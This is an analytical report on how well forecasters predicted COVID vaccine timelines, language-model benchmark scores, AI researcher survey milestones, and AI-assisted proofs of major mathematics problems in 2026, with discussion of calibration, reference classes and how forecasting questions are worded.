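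The superforecasters' later revisions allow a rough test of whether they were just unlucky. By September 2020 they had raised their forecast from 9% in May to 70%. A forecast that takes account of everything known should equal the average of the values it may have later. If the chance of reaching 70% or more is *q*, that average is at least 0.7*q*, so *q* can't exceed 0.09/0.7, or 13%. UnHerd gives the May figure as 5%, which would lower the limit to 7%. Either the superforecasters had a fairly rare run of good news, or they had missed something in May. That summer, early trials went fairly well and the virus kept spreading, but the continued spread was predictable. Dattani suspects that they had anchored on "peacetime" timelines and on the statements of cautious experts. One event can't prove this explanation, but it is more likely than bad luck alone.

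General carelessness is a less likely explanation. Good Judgment reviewed its superforecasters' answers to nine questions about reopening, such as when baseball would return, and found eight accurate (*COVID-19*, 2022). Most of those questions were about what organizations would decide within a few months, much like the questions that had earned superforecasters their name.

Forecasts remained too cautious until the trial results came out. In October 2020, with the large trials well under way, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020) combined a model with experts' opinions and gave only a 50% chance that a vaccine would be approved by the end of April 2021. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9.

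The record for developing a vaccine has fallen from four years to eleven months, and governments have backed a "100 Days Mission" to develop the next pandemic vaccine even faster. The mRNA technique will still be available, and regulators can prioritize another vaccine. But if the next disease infects few people, a trial may take years to record enough cases, however well funded it is.

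## Language models and their test scores, 2021 to 2025

People who forecast the progress of language models had hardly any historical record to rely on, whereas many vaccine forecasters relied too heavily on a long one. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs and solve problems. Researchers track its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with public scores. Several groups began collecting forecasts of these scores in 2021, when most people's predictions were far too low. A survey about 2025 produced much better forecasts.

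### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The two best known were MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong American high-school students, and MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether a system could understand short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could recognise pictures altered to fool it.

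The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their central estimates.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the record had been about 44%, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Systems improved somewhat faster than forecast at understanding videos, but somewhat more slowly at recognising altered pictures.

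Forecasters had expected the highest MATH score to reach 52% in 2025, but it was within two points of that by 2022. Steinhardt had been surprised that even the 2025 forecast was so high, because he thought most people would solve fewer than half of the problems.

The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on the day the question resolved. A day's delay would have left the record at about 7% and made the forecast of 12.7% look too optimistic. A score on one date is therefore a noisy test of forecasters, although a delay would not have improved the forecasts for later years.

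Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's website did limit how wide a distribution they could enter. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions, missed the MATH result by even more than the group did. He later said there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They worked without the limit and gave a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% by then.

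Specialists seem to have expected even less. One person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any AI system. The researchers who built the benchmark had noticed that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger. According to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models.

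They were largely right about size. Google's general-purpose model PaLM had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but scored only about 9%. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematics, which raised the score to about 34%. Having Minerva attempt each problem many times and choosing its most common answer raised the score to 50.3%. Extending the trend in size would have predicted PaLM's score well but greatly underestimated Minerva's.

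A commenter on Steinhardt's review suggested that the first year of other new benchmarks would be a better reference class. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted working this out afterwards.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, when the records reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that just combining two published methods could achieve 74.2%. Two results are too few to rank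 forecasters with much confidence.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the MMLU record. One participant in the forecasting contests said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Some people, like the butcher in Taleb's story, already knew what would surprise everyone else.

### What the XPT participants expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected its forecasts between June and October 2022, so participants had a chance to take Minerva's results into account. They forecast scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. They also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

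In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to each outcome:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
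| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. For the olympiad, the ratio was 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes were not independent. Better language models produced all four, so together they count as somewhere between one surprise and four.

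Part of the superforecasters' error came from outdated information. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt concluded that they had failed to anticipate Minerva, and that the experts may have done better partly because they heard of it in time. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament, but not by enough.

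The participants also greatly underestimated spending. Planned Obsolescence notes that both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The experts had started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked, so in this case discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

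Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, while a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant. The accuracy of superforecasters and experts differed by topic, however, because superforecasters expected less change from both AI and clean technology. This made them less accurate than experts on the AI questions and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

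Later forecasts of AI show a similar order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. However, Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress.

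### Four surveys of AI researchers

Benchmark contests began only recently, but AI Impacts, the project that counted sudden jumps in technology, has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations describe the topic only vaguely and offer payment, so that people with strong opinions about AI are not the only ones who answer.

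The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different group of respondents gets a similar question about every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, not whether employers will adopt the machines. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance that machines would have each ability.

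| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date by which AI could do every task barely moved in the six years to the summer of 2022, then came 13 years closer by October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publications instead of two, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the new respondents held similar views to the old ones, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

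The two columns should agree more closely than they do, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every job. But in the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and her colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the occupation question comes after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may lead people to think of obstacles. Another is that only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without major disruption.

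A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. The survey asks half of the respondents in which year the chance of reaching a milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks the rest how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers put even odds on machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's put even odds on it within 34 years.

AI Impacts combines both versions by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060, according to a preprint of the 2023 results by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

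Readers can therefore infer little from a date of 2047 rather than 2060 or 2035. The change between surveys is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. But the changes are not very consistent with each other either. The date when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their views about what it would do next.

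AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, 10% of the invited researchers responded. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Their people are the most likely to know about unannounced results.

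### Was the 2016 survey right?

The surveys' forecasts for nearer milestones can be tested. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' forecasts "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The experts had expected an AI system to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which is also when Alexander judged that it happened. Only one outcome was outside their 90% range. AI had not beaten the best people at the video game Angry Birds, though the experts had been nearly sure it would have by then.

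Six milestones arrived early and six late, but such a balanced record can still contain large errors. Planned Obsolescence agrees that the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated, but adds that games and robotics progressed more slowly than they expected, and language and programming faster. The survey would therefore have been a poor guide to which kind of AI to prepare for.

The 2022 survey covered the same milestones, and its forecasts were much worse. By June 2023, nine milestones had happened earlier than the median forecast and none later. However, none could have been late yet, because the earliest median forecast was 2024. The researchers' own probabilities are better evidence. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that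 early.

Some of the errors concerned milestones that AI had already reached. A system called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about things that had already happened. That cannot explain the errors on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

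Alexander suspects that the earlier success was partly luck. A researcher who considers a problem hard but not impossible may say "about six years" whenever anyone asks. That answer looks brilliant if the survey takes place six years before the breakthrough and foolish if it takes place six months before. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved three years later. This is halfway between the six years it would have moved if researchers had always given the same number of years and the zero it would have moved if they had kept to their original dates.

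The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones, starting with Angry Birds, had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This is another reason to doubt that they had a detailed picture of progress.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

A benchmark score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a problem right, and has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the problem is then *p*^20, so it solves 1.2% of such problems at 80% accuracy per step and 36% at 95%.

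In the table, each row halves the chance of a mistake in a single step.

| Mistakes per step | Steps right | Whole answers right | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.004% | 10.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% | 0.5 |

If each row took a year, someone who looked only at whole answers would see almost no successes for a year, then a few, and then gains of about 24 points a year, even though the rate of improvement had not changed. The logarithmic score for a correct answer, in the last column, falls by about half in each row, so a forecaster who followed it could extend a regular trend.

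The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happened on MATH. If every problem had 20 such steps, a score of 6.9% would mean a mistake in 12.5% of the steps, and 50.3% would mean a mistake in 3.4%. The forecast of 12.7% would correspond to 9.8%. So the forecasters expected the mistake rate to fall by about a fifth, but it fell by almost three-quarters. The curve explains why the miss was so large in percentage points, but the forecasters also greatly underestimated progress as measured by mistakes per step.

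Real problems do not have 20 equal steps, and a model that misreads a question may get every later step wrong. Problem solvers can also notice a mistake and go back. The example shows only that a sudden rise in a score is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether such jumps reflect real changes in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and his colleagues collected dozens of similar cases.

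If they were right, forecasters faced a serious problem, because a developer could train a larger model and find that it had a useful or dangerous skill that the previous model had shown no sign of.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers marked the answers. They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two marking rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest.

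They tested their explanation in three ways:

- **Partial credit.** They took GPT-3's arithmetic answers and counted how much of each was wrong, instead of marking it simply right or wrong. The scores then improved smoothly with size.
- **More questions.** A model that solves one problem in 500 will usually score zero on a test of 100. With much larger tests, even the small models did better than chance.
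- **Artificial jumps.** They made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough marking rule.

Wei and his colleagues had already written that exact marking might disguise gradual gains, but they thought it could not be the full explanation because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which require no long answer. Schaeffer and his co-authors pointed out that a model's confidence in the correct option can rise for a long time without affecting its score, which changes only when that option overtakes the others. When they used the Brier score, which takes confidence into account, those jumps disappeared too.

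The reply explains most of the sudden jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it may seem to. People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, so the harsh marking rule is often the one that matters in practice. To use a smooth measure, forecasters also need a record of it for earlier models and an understanding of how it translates into the score. The same conditions applied to predicting the 1919 jump in the transatlantic speed record.

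The argument also covers only what happens as models get larger, but most of Minerva's gain on MATH came from new methods.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of scores to study and had seen many earlier forecasts fail. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict how much AI would progress by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

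| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

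The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, which is impressive because assuming no change would have been far off on every benchmark. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, however. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the record from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the eventual result, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high.

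Forecasters slightly overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that companies cared about the benchmark and would train their models to do well on it. Others argued that scores usually rise quickly on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and cannot explain why the score stopped near 81%.

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. It implied that 38% of the tasks would remain unsolved, more than twice the actual share. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations participants had written and suggests two reasons. Some participants judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. The second error was more about the companies' behaviour than the models' ability, and it could affect any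 forecast of a record that depends on what companies choose to announce.

The OSWorld forecast also missed by a fairly large margin. Epoch AI called it close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later raised that score to 72.6%. The people who run OSWorld changed most of its tasks during the year, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

Participants could also give 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The average is close to the 80% expected under perfect calibration, but it rests on only five related outcomes in one year.

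The participants were not typical forecasters either. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. People who expect fast progress will make good forecasts in a year of fast progress, whether or not they understand its causes. But within the group, those who expected this by 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

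Even these enthusiasts underestimated how much money AI would make. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of the participants' 80% intervals contained the result.

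## AI in mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 were almost exact, but forecasts for later years were far too low. By September 2026 AI systems could solve 94% of the FrontierMath problems, and that month an AI system solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. In November a mathematician and an AI system together proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most surveys had put results like these in the 2030s or later.

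### FrontierMath and the doubling of small numbers

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might need several days to solve. AI systems solved about 2% of them. To try to stay ahead of the models, Epoch invited mathematicians to Berkeley the following May for its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, to work on problems "resistant to foreseeable AI".

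LEAP asked its panel about the benchmark in mid-2025 and gave the best score at the time as 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then, which LEAP counts as saturation. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% by the end of 2026. The best score passed 32% a year early and reached saturation more than four years before the end of 2030.

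Todd gives two reasons for his error. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The first rise looks small in percentage points, but both are doublings, and five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%.

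A score above 50% can't double, so the table uses odds, which are the number of solved problems per unsolved problem.

| Date | Score | Gain in points | Odds | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | | 0.02 | |
| Mid-2025 | 19% | 17 | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| End of 2025 | 41% | 22 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 53 | 15.7 | 4.5 |

Progress is fairly steady when measured in odds, which double about every ten weeks, though it seems to speed up sharply in 2026 when measured in percentage points. Todd's forecast of 32% implied one doubling between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, but six had occurred by September 2026. The experts' forecast of 75% implied fewer than four doublings in five and a half years.

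Someone in mid-2025 who extended the first two rows in percentage points would have predicted about 53% for September 2026, while extending them in odds would have given about 97%. This comparison makes the right method look more obvious than it was at the time, because the 25% that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024 was higher than LEAP's baseline half a year later. A forecaster who trusted OpenAI's figure would have seen a large jump and then no further progress for six months.

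### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

At the start of 2026, AI had solved few important open problems, which differ from benchmark problems in that nobody yet knows the answer. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in January that the models worked at about the level of contest problems. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto (2026) describes this view as obsolete by May. That month, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

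In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems, which a model had found using about $2,000 of computing at the company's public prices. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" and said the company had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* on the blog thezvi.

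The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each. Before September 2026, only one had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. On September 1, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two more. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts how they set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that worked in parallel and exchanged messages, constructed a counterexample, a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI published the proof on September 8.

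On October 6, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) counts 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems and says that they settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list, including the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, for certain puzzles made of many simple constraints, no fast method can tell those in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can. This assumes, as most computer scientists do, that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. If the conjecture is true, the standard approximate methods for many practical problems are already the best possible. Neither AI Impacts nor LEAP had asked about the conjecture by name, so the date of the result can't be compared with a survey forecast.

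The same release contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full version, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A proof in Lean starts from the axioms of mathematics and derives each step from earlier ones, and software rejects it if any step fails. In ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“*, the number theorist Vítězslav Kala said that people then have to check only that the program runs without errors and that its last line is the Riemann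 hypothesis. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

### What forecasters had expected

The table lists forecasts in the order in which people made them.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | A problem of Millennium type in 27 years, or about 2050 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | The same, about 2054 |
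| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A Millennium problem within a year to a year and a half |
| August to September 2025 | Median LEAP expert | A Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Dan Mayland, superforecaster | The same: 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Benjamin Todd | The same: 7% by the end of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | Riemann: "maybe 2050" |
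| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann: 2035 |

The 2023 figure comes from VentureBeat, and the later one from Todd, who reports the survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Over those fourteen months or so, the researchers' date for a solution moved about four years further away, while their date for machines that can do every task moved five years closer, to 2042. The two answers are just about compatible, since a machine could match every working mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved, but it is more likely that few respondents compared their answers.

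Forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the 277 experts gave a solution by 2030 at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth said 95% or more and the least confident tenth said 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts, so a good forecasting record made little difference in this case.

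Hassabis's forecast was the most accurate in the table. He said his company was working with mathematicians and close to solving one of the problems, which later press reports identified as Navier–Stokes. His eighteen-month forecast, counted from January 2025, ended in July 2026, two months before the solution came. He was wrong about who would find it. OpenAI solved it first, and a small play-money market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, had given his team a 22% chance.

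In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also predicted rapid progress of this kind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the prediction "pure fantasy", which presumably means he gave it a probability near zero. The predicted progress happened a little over a year later, which discredits a forecast near zero but would not have discredited one of 10% or 20%.

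It is harder to say whether forecasters should have believed Hassabis at the time. Mayland said the statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, and he had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". LEAP found that panelists with high forecasts often cited the statement, while those with low forecasts mostly did not mention it or dismissed what companies say. Forecasters who remembered what carmakers had promised for 2020 had good reason to dismiss such claims. But Hassabis had described a particular problem and an existing collaboration with specialists, so forecasters could look up how close the specialists thought they were. They had nothing comparable to check when Ford promised cars without steering wheels.

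### The two-year rule

Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 may still turn out to be right, although it looks like the worst in the table because two Millennium problems were solved more than a year before his deadline.

Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute how he reached his forecast. He started, as usual, with the wording, and took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had declared the problem solved. The Clay institute's rules for awarding the prize require that a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, that at least two years have passed since then, and that mathematicians around the world have accepted it. To qualify by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. Perelman's proof had taken more than seven years to get from publication to the award. Mayland therefore put the probability "almost to zero",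 and said he expected this to help his Brier score.

If the question resolves "no", his score will be 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for a forecast of 7% and 0.01 for the median expert's 10%. His score will be the best of the three even though AI had solved the problems, because he was forecasting the institute's timetable. His 2% forecast is therefore very little evidence of what he thought AI could do.

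His 40% for 2030 is much more informative. On his reading, a "yes" by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028, so he must have given at least a 40% chance to a solution being published within about three years. If he thought the institute would confirm only three in four such solutions in time, the figure would be 53%. He expected much faster progress than most of the panel, but the wording concealed this. In a pre-mortem, he also judged he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

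The median expert can't have read the rule as strictly. On the strict reading, a 10% chance for 2027 would have meant a 10% chance of a published solution within four months, which hardly anyone believed. Some of the panel's disagreement was therefore about what the question meant. Mayland similarly said that a badly defined question may get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

LEAP's own text is looser than his reading of it. It requires "credible reports by CMI" (the Clay institute) that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI, but it doesn't require the institute to award the prize. For help to count as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists would have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably beyond what people could have done without AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest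 Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as calling the Riemann announcement one of "historic significance", but the institute has not yet confirmed a solution. If it says before 2028 that the hypothesis has been proved, LEAP could reasonably answer "yes" long before anyone receives the million-dollar prize, and Mayland's score would be 0.96.

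Other questions about the same achievement have different requirements:

| Question | Who must solve the problem | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI, or people with substantial help from it | Credible reports by the Clay institute |
| Metaculus, on any Millennium problem | AI "operating independently" | A proof in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Play-money market on Navier–Stokes | Google DeepMind's team | Agreement among specialists |

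The second is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), where only 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof probably fails the requirement that the AI operate independently. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times, says that Claude was clearly not working autonomously, because Alpöge had prepared for years and steered it. It is less clear whether the Navier–Stokes result meets the requirement. OpenAI's staff did not supply the mathematics, but they moved agents from other problems when this one looked promising, told them about a related result that other agents had found, and passed the best ideas from group to group.

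Publication may take years in both cases. Claude's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in words ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge declined to release. The Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team found it does not match the Lean version. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code solves the problem and the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. A referee would have to resolve the discrepancy, and OpenAI has less reason to hurry because it does not intend to claim the prize.

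Even a delay as long as Perelman's would end in the early 2030s, so the AI Impacts respondents' median forecast would still be about twenty years too late.

### One success in 25 years, or in 700

Many LEAP panelists with low forecasts started from the historical record. Since 2000, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems. Mayland thought counting from 2000 made the problems look too easy, because they were much older than the prize. He put their average age at about 100 years.

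The same reference class gives quite different answers depending on when the count starts. Counting from 2000, the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been open for a combined total of about 150 years by 2025, with one solved. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the remaining six is about 4% a year, or 19% by the end of 2030, which is close to the panel's median of 20%. Counting from when each problem arose gives one solution in about 700 combined years, which lowers the chance to under 1% a year, or 4% by 2030.

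Both counts measure how fast people solved the problems without AI. Vaccine forecasters in 2020 had a similar difficulty, since their record came from years with less money and older methods. But they could assume that vaccines would still need human trials, whereas in mathematics the solver had changed from people to AI. Panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored the record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They were right this time, but people can make the same argument about any record, and they did so about driverless cars.

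Forecasting from the record also means treating the problems as equally hard, and specialists did not think they were. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be solved next (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had already developed the approach that OpenAI's system used. Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used a related approach to solve a simpler version of the problem, without viscosity, and were working on the full one. A forecaster who asked specialists which problem was closest to being solved would have learned more than one who averaged over all seven.

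### Whether hard tests resemble open problems

Many forecasters knew how quickly AI's test scores were rising but doubted that this would lead to discoveries. One mathematician on the LEAP panel pointed out that olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI still solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Several thought that language models only match patterns, so solving a Millennium problem would require an entirely new kind of system. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems.

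Todd shared some of this doubt. He says he gave 7% because he did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so soon, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In fact, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture came months before FrontierMath saturated, and the Navier–Stokes proof came in the same month that it saturated.

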